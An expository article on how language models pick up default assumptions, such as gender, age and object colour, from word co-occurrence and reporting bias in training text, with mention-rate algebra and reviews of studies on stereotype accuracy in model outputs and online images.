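# When stereotypes learned from training text are reliable: default inferences in language models

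## How word counts in training text become default assumptions

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one word after another, which it learns to do from very large collections of human writing. Requests to a model nearly always leave out details. Someone who asks for a short story about an engineer seldom specifies the engineer's sex, age or nationality, yet the story will need at least some of these. A *default inference* is what a model assumes about a person or situation when the prompt does not specify it. Default inferences come mainly from *co-occurrence*, the appearance of two words or phrases near each other in a text, for example in the same sentence. Many default inferences are stereotypes in the ordinary sense, which does not by itself make them false. To check whether one is accurate, researchers compare it with the *base rate*, the real share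 of a population that has the attribute, as given by *reference data* such as a census, a survey or a health record.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of gap. The researchers prompted the model for a story opening that includes "the full name of the main character, who is a [occupation]". If the occupation is "engineer", the model has to invent the engineer's name, and the name almost always indicates the character's gender. In a sample of 3,000 stories, software that inferred gender from names alone agreed with the researchers' own reading 98.77% of the time.

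Models fill in other missing details the same way. When the prompt gave no age, protagonists in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) had a median age of 30, although only 24% of the stories stated an age. The nurse in the stories of *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) was almost always called Sarah, and her partner was a man called Marcus. In *ProText* (2026), models that received a text without gendered pronouns added "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Models can also infer the job from the person. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, made 95.2% of people with men's names engineers, compared with 22.2% of people with women's names, proportions that match no real labour force.

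### What pretraining picks up

Most default inferences start in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from general text. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. Billions or trillions of these steps produce a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, using instructions, human preferences or checkable tasks.

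A toy case shows why this procedure copies proportions. Suppose the training text contains "the engineer opened" 1,000 times, followed 800 times by "his" and 200 times by "her". If the model gives "his" the probability p and "her" the probability 1 − p, its average penalty in training is

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at exactly p = 0.8. Nothing in the expression refers to engineers, only to sentences about them. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, state the general condition: the probabilities of a text model match those of real events only if the text consists solely of faithful reports, in the proportions in which the events happen. They add that this is not a common scenario.

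Real text rarely repeats a phrase a thousand times, so a model has to apply statistics from one context to similar ones. Two kinds of co-occurrence matter. Direct co-occurrence links words that appear side by side, such as "boat" and "dock", while indirect co-occurrence links words that appear near the same other words, such as "boat" and "ship", whether or not they ever appear together.

Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, tested which kind carries social associations. They worked with simple word-meaning models, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from its neighbours. One such model, GloVe, had already reproduced ten associations known from psychological experiments on people, among them flowers with pleasant words and men's names with careers. Apsel and Jones went back to the raw counts, in about 67 million tokens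 of web text, and scored each pair of words by

log₂ [ P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word)) ],

where "both" means within five words of each other and negative scores count as zero. The score is high when two words meet more often than their separate frequencies would produce by chance. For indirect co-occurrence they compared each word's strongest neighbours instead.

Nine of the ten associations appeared in direct co-occurrence counts and five in indirect ones. The exception in the direct counts was the link between mental illness (as against physical illness) and words for temporary things. Its effect size was 0.34 in direct counts, which is not significant, and 1.71 in indirect ones. So a table of which words appear near each other is enough to produce nearly all the biases tested. This does not prove that GloVe acquired them this way, and a modern language model is far more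 complicated.

In the gender and career result, men's names were equally close to career words and family words. The whole effect came from women's names, which were further from career words and closer to family words than men's names were. The apparent association between men and careers therefore reflected how people wrote about women in this text.

### The mention-rate formula

Between the world and the text stands a selection: most engineers never appear in any document. The *mention rate* is how likely a real instance of something is to be written about and kept in the training text. Take a population of N engineers in which a share p has some attribute. Let m₁ be the mention rate of those who have it and m₀ the mention rate of those who do not. The text then contains about N × p × m₁ engineers with the attribute and N × (1 − p) × m₀ without it. Dividing one by the other gives

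odds in text = [p / (1 − p)] × [m₁ / m₀],

or, in words, the odds in the world times the ratio of the two mention rates. (Odds are the share with the attribute divided by the share without it, so 30% corresponds to 30/70, or 0.43. If some people appear many times, m₁ and m₀ become average numbers of mentions and the formula still holds.)

The result does not depend on N or on how rare mentions are overall. A text collection that mentions only one engineer in a million still supports a sound inference, provided engineers with the attribute are as likely to be mentioned as engineers without it. If the two groups are not equally likely to be mentioned, adding more text of the same kind does not help.

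If an occupation is 30% women and writers mention each man in it twice as often as each woman, women will make up only 17.6% of the mentions (30 of every 170). This could happen even if every sentence in the text were true, so fact-checking each sentence wouldn't catch it.

This distortion is *sampling bias*, meaning any process that makes the cases in the text unrepresentative of the cases in the world. One kind is *reporting bias*, the tendency of writers to leave out the obvious and mention the unusual. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) gave reporting bias an early formal treatment in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, using photo captions. They split the probability that a caption mentions an object into the probability that the object is in the picture and the probability that someone mentions it given that it is there. For 73 kinds of object, they had both captions and a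 separate record of what each photograph contained. The most neglected kind appeared in captions about half as often as in the pictures, even though the captioners' task was to describe what they saw.

### Comparing two groups

Many stereotypes are about one group having more of some attribute than another. Suppose 2% of people in each of two groups have an unusual attribute that attracts writers' attention. In a group of 1,000, 20 people have it and 980 don't. If the attribute makes a mention ten times more likely in one group, those 20 people get 200 mentions for every 980 mentions of the others, or about 17% of the total. If it makes a mention only five times more likely in the other group, they get 100 for every 980, or about 9%.

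| Case | Group | Share in the world | Attribute makes a mention likelier by | Share in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same factor | A | 2% | 10 times | 17% |
| Same factor | B | 2% | 10 times | 17% |
| Different factors | A | 2% | 10 times | 17% |
| Different factors | B | 2% | 5 times | 9% |

When text misstates how common a trait is by the same large factor in two groups, the rate it implies for each group is badly wrong, but the ratio between them is right. If the factor differs between the groups, the text shows a difference even when the true rates are equal.

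Epidemiologists have long used the same algebra, because hospital patients are not a random sample of the population either. *Considerations for viral co-infection studies in human populations* (Chin, Foxman and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' theorem to show that the odds ratio in a sample (the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other) equals the odds ratio in the population times a factor M. For text, M is the mention ratio m₁/m₀ in one group divided by the mention ratio in the other. In the paper's example of two viruses, people reach the clinic with probability 0.01 if they have neither virus, 0.1 with one and 1 with both. The sample is very unrepresentative, but each virus multiplies the chance of inclusion by ten whether or not the other is present, so M is 1 and the odds ratio is the same in the sample as in the population. If the probabilities are instead 0.1 with neither,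 0.2 or 0.3 with one (depending on which) and 1 with both, M is 1.67 and two unrelated viruses look linked in the sample.

Chung and Lin (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, get a compatible result from regression models. When inclusion depends only on the outcome, the odds ratio is correct but the overall level shifts. When inclusion depends on both outcome and group, both are wrong. The two-virus example is an exception to this second rule, since inclusion depends on both viruses but the odds ratio is still correct because their effects on inclusion multiply. The odds ratio is correct if the ratio m₁/m₀ is the same in every group, even if the groups have different mention rates.

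In Chung and Lin's remaining case, inclusion in the text depends only on a person's group. Suppose writers mention men twice as often as women, whatever their jobs. The share of engineers within each sex will be correct in the text, but the share of women among engineers will be too low. The text is therefore a sound basis for guessing a man's occupation, but not for guessing an engineer's sex.

The comparison between groups is right for odds ratios but not for percentage points. Suppose the true shares are 2% and 4%, and people with the attribute are ten times as likely to be mentioned in both groups. The text then shows about 17% and 29%. The odds ratio is still about 2, but the gap has grown from 2 points to more than 12. Anyone who subtracts one share from the other will find *stereotype exaggeration*, a larger difference between groups than the reference data show, even though writers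 treated both groups alike.

If the mention rates were known, dividing by M would correct the bias. Barnett, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias*, made this kind of correction for a trial in which family doctors screened arthritis patients for anxiety and depression. After six months, the screened patients had 1.39 times the odds of high pain, but interviews suggested that doctors had left out some patients with a good outlook. If all the omitted patients had low pain, the selection factor was 1.52 and the corrected odds ratio was 1.39/1.52, or 0.91, which no longer indicates harm. Barnett and colleagues call that assumption extreme, but they knew how many patients had been eligible. No one knows how many engineers were never written about, so any check on a default inference needs reference data from outside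 the text.

### Where the error enters

An error can enter at four points: what people write, what developers keep, what the model learns, and how someone asks it.

A group's mention rate depends on how often writers mention it and how often filters keep those pages, and the two effects multiply. If writers mention men twice as often as women, and a filter then keeps pages about men one and a half times as often, the ratio is three to one, and an occupation that is 30% women appears to be 12.5% women. Developers' choices about which text to keep also have measurable effects on models more generally. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports on a model with 3.36 billion parameters, trained separately on three web collections, C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks, accuracy was higher when the collection's word frequencies were closer to those of the test.

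A model never reproduces the proportions in its training text perfectly, and post-training may change them on purpose. Chen and colleagues found male protagonists in 82% of the stories by GPT-2 XL, a model from before post-training became routine. The ten newer models they tested typically wrote female protagonists in 65% to more than 80% of stories. The researchers suspect that post-training caused the shift, which is reasonable, but GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

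The correct output for a language model depends on what it is asked to do. Wagner and Abend explain this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model continuing a sentence about the coin should produce "heads" as often as writers do, which may be more than 60% of the time. A model predicting the next toss should answer "heads" every time, because that maximises its accuracy. Only a model stating the probability should output 60%. The settings for generating text also matter. If a word has an 80% probability, always taking the most probable word makes it appear 100% of the time. A "temperature" of 0.5, a setting that favours likely words, squares the odds, so four to one becomes sixteen to one, or 94%.

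Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who most often performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They then put the same question to language models, and separately had the models write scripts and other media about a person in each role. The direct answers followed the local survey closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. In the generated media, the eight models as a group shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to +2. Chen and colleagues found a surplus of women instead, so the direction of the error evidently varies. Language may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues prompted in English, while Kazemi and colleagues found the large shifts in Hindi, Swahili and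 Yoruba, and only small, non-significant ones when they prompted in English about India, Kenya and Nigeria.

Letting a model reason before it answers can also change the result. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave models a word-sorting task on fifteen stereotypes, scored from 0 for no bias to 1 for a complete match with the stereotype. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. An OpenAI model with built-in reasoning averaged 0.13, compared with 0.41 for one without it. Reasoning made almost no difference to the Gemini and Llama models. It also did not produce a comparable reduction for non-social words with a slant in ordinary usage, such as "cause", which tends to appear near words for bad things. If reasoning had simply replaced word statistics with considered knowledge, both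 kinds of association should have weakened. Post-training aimed at social stereotypes would explain the pattern better, though the experiment did not test that.

These errors can cancel out when they run in opposite directions. If the engineers a model invents match census figures, the model may have learned from balanced text, or it may have learned from skewed text and then been shifted by an equal amount in the opposite direction. In the second case, the match will probably not carry over to another language or type of request.

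### Three standards of reliability

"Reliable" can mean that a default inference gives the right proportion (30% of these workers are women), the right comparison between groups (this occupation has more women than that one), or the best guess about one person. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

In the stories studied by Chen and colleagues, each of the ten models produced fewer men than American labour statistics show, by 14 to 29 percentage points when averaged over 106 occupations. A surplus or shortage of one group everywhere, whatever the real differences, is a *uniform shift*. The models were more accurate in how they ranked the occupations by gender. On Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, they scored between 0.34 and 0.66 against the labour statistics. Every model scored higher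 against people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, between 0.46 and 0.74, so the rankings were partly right but closer to the stereotype than to the workforce.

The best guess about one person can stay the same even when the text misstates a group's share. In the occupation that is 30% women but 17.6% women in the text, the best guess about an unknown worker is "man" on either figure, and it is right 70% of the time. The guess gets worse when the skew moves a share across one half. If women are 55% of an occupation but writers mention each man twice as often as each woman, the text shows 38% women, and the guess "man" is right only 45% of the time.

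Guessing the most likely gender every time also distorts the overall proportion of women. In the first occupation, where 30% of workers are women, a model that always answers "man" is right about 70% of individuals, but its answers imply that the occupation has no women. If it instead answers "woman" at random 30% of the time, the proportion is correct, but it is right about only 58% of individuals (0.3² + 0.7²). The model can avoid this trade-off only by stating the probability.

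The third standard does not apply to an invented person, because there is nobody to be right about. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Who Should Be Generated?*, where six current models each invented an American chief executive 30 times. Between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. No single character is an error, so only the distribution can be judged, and that judgement depends on the target. Women are 33.0% of chief executives in the United States and 49.8% of its residents. Zheng and colleagues argue that the workforce figure is the proper target only if someone defends reproducing the workforce as the aim. That is not the aim of most fiction, but it is the aim of a researcher who generates characters to stand in for real executives. For that purpose, even 77% is 44 points too high.

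## Typical colours and everyday events: what texts leave unsaid

Sampling bias is easier to study in the colours of fruit than in occupations, where prejudice, a changing workforce and deliberate post-training can all affect the result. Nobody has a stake in whether bananas are yellow, so when a model gets their colour wrong, the most likely cause is writers' choice of which bananas to describe.

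Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books. If the world holds four yellow bananas for every green one, the mention-rate formula implies that writers are about 17 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one. The usual explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity (1975), which is that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Listeners already assume that a banana is yellow, so mentioning it adds no information, whereas calling a banana green lets them know that it isn't ripe.

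Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), found examples of the same distortion in phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time", and writers mentioned someone's eyes about 390 times as often as someone's spleen.

Rarity alone does not explain what people write about, since few would mention a scratch on the arm, however unusual. Gordon and Van Durme argue that writers also report what they value or find interesting, even when it is ordinary. Brown hair still appears in text more often than red hair (about 595,000 times against 383,000). Anyone relying on those counts would correctly guess that brown hair is more common, but would greatly overestimate the share of redheads.

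For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme also had a record of the real world, American transport statistics for 2006. Dividing their phrase counts by the number of crashes gives a rough mention rate for each vehicle:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

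The text also covers other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing rows. Motorcycles crashed more than 1,200 times as often as planes, yet the text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

### Small models repeated the text

Language models do more than count phrases, but three early ones matched the real frequency of events less closely than raw phrase counts did. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Shwartz and Choi had BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 complete openings such as "The person is", then compared the scores of different verbs with how often each event happens in an American's lifetime. The mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 for identical distributions), was 2.94 for the phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. The models gave some weight to every action, including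 ones that the phrase counts missed, but they greatly exaggerated rare events. BERT overestimated dying, perhaps because it had learned from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which learned from web text, overestimated being murdered or arrested.

This test partly penalises models for predicting text accurately. People seldom write "breathing" after "The person is", so a good model should give that word a low probability. Colour allows a better test because the prompt can specify the usual case, as in "Most bananas are ...".

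Paik and colleagues used prompts of this kind and checked the answers against human ratings of 521 common objects. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate from 1 to 5 how often each object appears in each of 11 basic colours. The researchers then converted the ratings into shares, which made lemons, for example, 73% yellow. Every batch of 25 objects included spinach, and the researchers rejected any batch in which spinach was not more than half green. They chose ratings over counting pixels in photographs because lighting varies and image collections are unrepresentative too. The ratings record people's beliefs about colour, but people form those beliefs by looking at objects.

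Of the 521 objects, 198 had a single typical colour (carrots), 208 had a few (apples) and 115 could be any colour (shirts). In Google Books, a colour word came directly before 5.6% of mentions of the single-colour objects and 20.3% of mentions of the any-colour ones, as Grice's maxim would predict. The colour rankings of the text-only models, none larger than 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the phrase counts from the books, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with the human ratings.

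The models did worst on single-colour objects. On Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure on which 0 is a perfect match, GPT-2 scored 0.39 for these objects and 0.09 for any-colour ones. Paik and colleagues attribute the difference to reporting bias, since writers have least reason to state a colour that everyone assumes. Reporting bias is probably part of the explanation, but the measure also inflates the difference. Even without reporting bias, a model that spread its guesses evenly over all 11 colours would score well on any-colour objects such as shirts and badly on single-colour ones such as carrots. The models' average rank correlation was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.40 for single-colour objects and 0.43 for any-colour ones. Stronger evidence of a problem is that GPT-2 identified the top colour for only 40% of the single-colour objects, the ones on which people agree most,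 while phrase counts alone identified it for 44%.

### Much larger models recovered the colours

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), using models that included Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3. Their prompt began "It is known that most bananas have the color". With five worked examples in the prompt, PaLM named the right colour for 53% of single-colour objects at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 62 billion and 81% at 540 billion. The largest GPT-3 reached 82%. Liu and colleagues count only one of ten errors by the largest PaLM as a clear mistake, calling a picnic basket red. Across all objects, PaLM's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew, while its correlation with phrase counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

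The examples mattered about as much as model size. Without them, the largest PaLM was right for 53% of single-colour objects, the same as the smallest PaLM with them. The large model had plausibly learned the colours but needed the examples to indicate what kind of answer to give.

Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, found that larger models did no better when tested on the colours, shapes, materials and sizes of objects. But they compared only small models, whereas Liu and colleagues tested models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters.

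By 2026, some researchers were studying the opposite problem, models that default to an object's typical colour too strongly. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) tests models on 1,146 nouns, offering each object's primary and secondary colours in both orders. When a model picks the primary colour both times, the researchers insert the secondary colour into its internal representation of the object and check whether it can report that colour instead of its default.

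### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Events are a harder test than colours, because the same words can describe an ordinary event or an absurd one. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave five models pairs of sentences and checked whether the models assigned the more plausible sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored 93% to 98% when one event was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". They scored 74% to 84% when one event was only unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

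People also found the unlikely events only slightly harder than the impossible ones. Their ratings matched the researchers' labels for 95% of the unlikely pairs and all of the impossible ones. The gap between people and models also appears when the sentence mentions only one person. On pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", human ratings were right 99% of the time and the models averaged 89%.

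The mention-rate formula shows how text could produce this gap. An impossible event has zero odds in the world, so its odds in text are also zero whatever the ratio of mention rates, apart from what fiction adds. An unlikely event has small odds, but the ratio can be very large, so the event may appear in text as often as an ordinary one. Kauf and colleagues give the same explanation without the formula, and add one about grammar. The verb "bought" needs a subject that can act, and a model can learn this from the verb's usual subjects without learning how often people buy laptops.

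Later work casts doubt on the high scores for impossible events. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on pairs of sentences in which the impossible sentence ends with the word more closely related to the context. One pair was "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" and the same sentence ending in "explorer". Brakes are more closely related to cars, but only an explorer could write a ticket. On pairs like this, every model they tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. A separate series of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters showed no improvement with size.

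But sentence probabilities may understate what these models have learned. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) took matched sentences, such as ones about chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable) or fire (impossible). For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the numbers a model computes internally as it processes the sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, sorting new sentences by these average differences worked at least as well as sorting them by probability, and sometimes far better. This method also did better on misleading pairs from the collection that supplied the brake and the explorer. The distinction between improbable and impossible was the last to emerge in training.

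The largest model Lepori and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, and Michaelov and colleagues tested only base models, so neither result applies directly to the assistants of late 2026.

### How a model can recover an unstated fact

Writers do sometimes state the obvious, in encyclopedias, children's books and sentences that begin with "most". Green bananas are overrepresented in text because of sentences about particular bananas, whereas someone who writes "most bananas are" will probably finish with "yellow". Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may have learned this use of "most", but allow that they may simply remember longer passages that resemble the prompt. They could not tell which, partly because they counted phrases in Google Books and Wikipedia rather than in the models' training text.

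Indirect evidence is more common. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Gordon and Van Durme recommended mining such sentences for common knowledge. When Shwartz and Choi tried a version of this by adding "yet" and "but" sentences to a test of cause and effect, accuracy fell for four of five models. One model rated as plausible a sentence saying that a cook had run out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water. It had linked onions with tears but had not learned the effect of "not". Those models were small, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

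A photograph shows a banana's colour whether or not the caption mentions it. Zhang and colleagues compared Paik and colleagues' ratings with labels people had attached to photographs. The top colour matched for 80% of single-colour objects, but for only 36% when they took the colours from Wikipedia. For example, the colour Wikipedia mentions most often for penguins is blue, because one species is called the blue penguin. The largest PaLM model, trained on text alone, did about as well on a similar set of objects, so images are not essential for this task.

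Even when a model is trained on images, it matters which facts the captions put into words. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a web collection of about two billion images, describe where objects are relative to each other, and another 0.1% mention something that is absent. Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, more data and more parameters did not improve judgements of position or of before and after, and improved the handling of negation very little. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 91.5% on positions but 22% on negation, where guessing would score 25%. Asking people for the missing information did help. When they captioned 100 photographs under ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions contained a negation, compared with 52% when the instructions requested one.

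Kamath and colleagues set colours aside as an easier case, because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, while "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. This difference helps reconcile their result with Liu and colleagues' success. Scale can correct reporting bias when the typical case appears somewhere in the training data, in a form the model can connect to the question. Scale has helped little where the information is almost absent, or where associated words favour the wrong answer.

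### Whether this carries over to social groups

People who write that most bananas are yellow have seen many bananas, but a claim that most nurses are women may come from a labour survey or from hearsay, and a model learns from both. When Kazemi and colleagues asked models directly who does a job, the answers followed local opinion much more closely than the models' stories did, so a direct question seems to have an effect similar to that of the word "most". However, their survey recorded people's beliefs about the jobs rather than who actually held them.

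Indirect evidence has a similar weakness. Writers say "male nurse" for the same reason that they say "green banana", and a model can infer from the phrase that nurses are usually women. Strictly, though, the phrase is evidence of what the writer expects, not of how many nurses are women. Expectations about bananas match the frequencies because everyone sees bananas in shops, but when writers rarely meet a group, their expectations may be only a stereotype. A model that learns the stereotype perfectly will be no closer to the base rate. Photographs avoid this problem because they show a doctor's apparent sex even when the caption omits it, but they may not be representative, since somebody chose which doctors to photograph.

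Colour is also easier to infer than the make-up of a workforce. A carrot is nearly always orange, so a model only has to pick the most likely colour. The largest PaLM named the top colour correctly for 81% of single-colour objects, but its ranking of all 11 colours for those objects had a correlation of only 0.63 with people's rankings. For an occupation that is 30% women, the model has to get the proportion right, and even a perfect ranking would not provide that proportion.

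## The age of working women: a difference found in media but not in the workforce

Few people know the average age of accountants, so a mistaken belief about it can last. Age is useful for testing such beliefs because it is an exact number that governments record. In 2023, the median age in the American labour force was 41.7 for men and 41.4 for women, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median age of the labor force, by sex, race, and ethnicity* (2024). In 2003, the median age was half a year higher for women than for men.

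*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compares the near-equal ages of women and men in the workforce with their portrayal in nearly 1.4 million images and videos, nine language models and about 40,000 résumés written by ChatGPT. Women were portrayed as younger than men in all of these sources.

### Younger women in online images

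The researchers started with 3,495 words for kinds of people, including occupations such as "physicist" and social roles such as "neighbour". They collected the top 100 Google image results for each word, then repeated most of the searches with "female" or "male" in front, which produced 657,035 images containing faces. They added images and videos from Wikipedia, Flickr, YouTube and IMDb, a film and television database.

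Three online workers judged the sex of each face from the Google searches and placed it in one of seven age groups, such as 25–34 or 35–54. On average, women were 0.37 of an age group younger than men in the plain searches and 0.29 younger in the searches that specified a sex. The gap was 0.71 in Wikipedia's images. These figures do not convert directly into years because the middle groups vary in width from 6 to 20 years.

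Judging age from a face is error-prone, and people who expect women to be younger may judge them to be younger than they are. Software labelled some of the other collections, and Marian Blanco Ruiz, a communication researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025), objected that the measuring tools can introduce bias of their own. To check their human judges for bias, Guilbeault and colleagues tested them on faces of known age and found no difference in accuracy between the sexes. They also used dated photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public, so no one had to guess their ages. The women were younger than the men by 6.5 years on IMDb, 3.3 years on Wikipedia and 5.35 years in Google's images.

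The celebrity photographs resolve the doubt about labels, but the women in them really were younger than the men. Guilbeault told Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025) that the gap reflects hiring in the entertainment industry. An accurate set of photographs can still give a false picture of working people if older men and younger women are more likely to be famous.

In this case, the factor in the mention-rate formula differs between groups. Suppose the workforce has no age gap between the sexes, with half the workers of each sex over 42. If websites show men over 42 one and a half times as often as younger men, but women over 42 only three-quarters as often as younger women, then 60% of the men in the pictures are over 42, compared with 43% of the women.

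### What the census can and cannot rule out

"Working women are younger" can mean that occupations with more women have younger workers, or that the women in an occupation are younger than the men in it. Official figures contradict the first claim. Across 594 occupations in 2023, the correlation between the share of women and the median age was −0.05, and the correlation was not significantly different from zero in any year from 2011 to 2023.

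The evidence that this age difference is absent from the workforce is thinner. Guilbeault and colleagues believed that no available data broke down individual occupations by both sex and age, so they compared five broad industries, to which they could match 867 of their words. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, but Google's images showed men as older. In management, the age gap was larger in the images than in any of the census years.

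Industry averages can hide large differences between occupations. The average age was 42 for female lawyers and 50 for male lawyers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *More Than 1 in 3 Lawyers Are Women* (2018). *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (Young, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives average ages of 47.9 for female physicians and 54.2 for male physicians. Both professions admitted few women until recent decades, so their oldest members are mostly men. The overall median ages of working women and men can still be equal because older women are more common in other work. In 2024, office and administrative jobs employed 18.6% of working women aged 65 and over, compared with 13.8% of those aged 25 to 34 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics).

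Some of the publicity did not make this distinction. The summary in Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* gives doctors and bankers as examples of jobs in which the census shows no age difference between the sexes. The study did not test individual occupations, and the statement is wrong for doctors.

The distinction also affects one of the study's main findings, that the age gap in images is widest for occupations with high status and pay. Law and medicine have both, so part of this pattern may be a real age difference, which the images may or may not exaggerate. The pattern is also weak, because the gap had a correlation of only 0.08 with status, as rated by 1,002 Americans, and 0.11 with earnings. Neither explains much more than 1% of the variation in the gap.

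Delecourt gave Mother Jones a different argument, that the images must be wrong because women live longer and so the average woman is older than the average man. That comparison suits a word like "neighbour", which covers people of all ages, but not "banker", because most of women's extra years come after retirement.

### The same association in text

Make-up and photo filters cannot affect text, though they might explain why women look younger in pictures. Guilbeault and colleagues measured associations in text using nine language models, including GloVe, GPT-2 Large and GPT-4. For GPT-2 Large, they wrote 50 sentences for each end of a scale from female to male, such as "she is a girl" and "he is a boy", and did the same for a scale from young to old. They placed each of the 3,495 words on both scales by how close the model's internal numbers for the word were to those for the sentences.

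Words with more male associations also tended to have older associations, with a correlation of 0.87. "Intern" and "secretary" were near the young, female end, and "chairman of the board" was near the old, male end. The closest real-world equivalent is the correlation of −0.05 between an occupation's share of women and its median age. The match is inexact because many of the 3,495 words are not occupations. The age gaps among lawyers and doctors don't count against this comparison, which is between occupations rather than within them.

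However, a correlation only ranks the words and gives no age gap in years. Some of the correlation may reflect seniority at work rather than age. For the simpler models, the words that marked the old end of the scale included "senior", which can describe a 30-year-old manager. Longer word lists gave the same result, but they also included "senior".

### How image searches affected people's estimates

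The researchers next tested whether online images change what people believe. In November 2023, 459 Americans each considered 22 occupations from a list of 54, mostly in science, technology and the arts. One group searched Google Images for each occupation, uploaded a picture and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group uploaded pictures of unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same estimates.

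People who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver told Science Media Centre Spain that this shows image searches widened the perceived age gap by 5.46 years. That overstates the effect, because participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already imagined young women in a job could have picked a picture of a young woman for that reason.

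Comparisons with the control group give smaller numbers. When participants uploaded a picture of a woman, their age estimates were 1.75 years lower than the control group's, and when they uploaded a picture of a man, their estimates were 0.64 years higher. Control participants, who had not seen any pictures of workers, also estimated an age 2.15 years lower when they thought an occupation was mostly female. The searches widened that gap by 0.84 years. This is the better estimate of what the images added, although it compares the sex of the person in a picture with the sex that control participants thought most common in the job.

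The main result on hiring preferences is that control-group participants preferred older new employees for occupations they considered more male, with a correlation of 0.58. These participants had not searched for images of workers, so the result shows a preference they already had.

The participants' average age estimates for occupations correlated with the census medians, but they went wrong when they used the sex associated with an occupation to guess its workers' ages. The correlation fits the view of some psychologists that common stereotypes are mostly right. *Why Did a Major Paper Ignore Evidence About Gender Stereotypes*, a Nautilus essay by a social psychologist, calls the accuracy of beliefs about the sexes one of the most replicable findings in the field.

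### From a false age to a lower rating

Guilbeault and colleagues ran the résumé study in June 2024 using GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. Each prompt named an applicant and one of the 54 occupations, and asked for a résumé with a date of birth, a graduation date and the years of relevant experience. The 16 female and 16 male names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The model generated 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in total, and another 5,400 from prompts without a name.

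Women were on average 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model invented the applicant's name and gender itself, men were still 1.3 years older.

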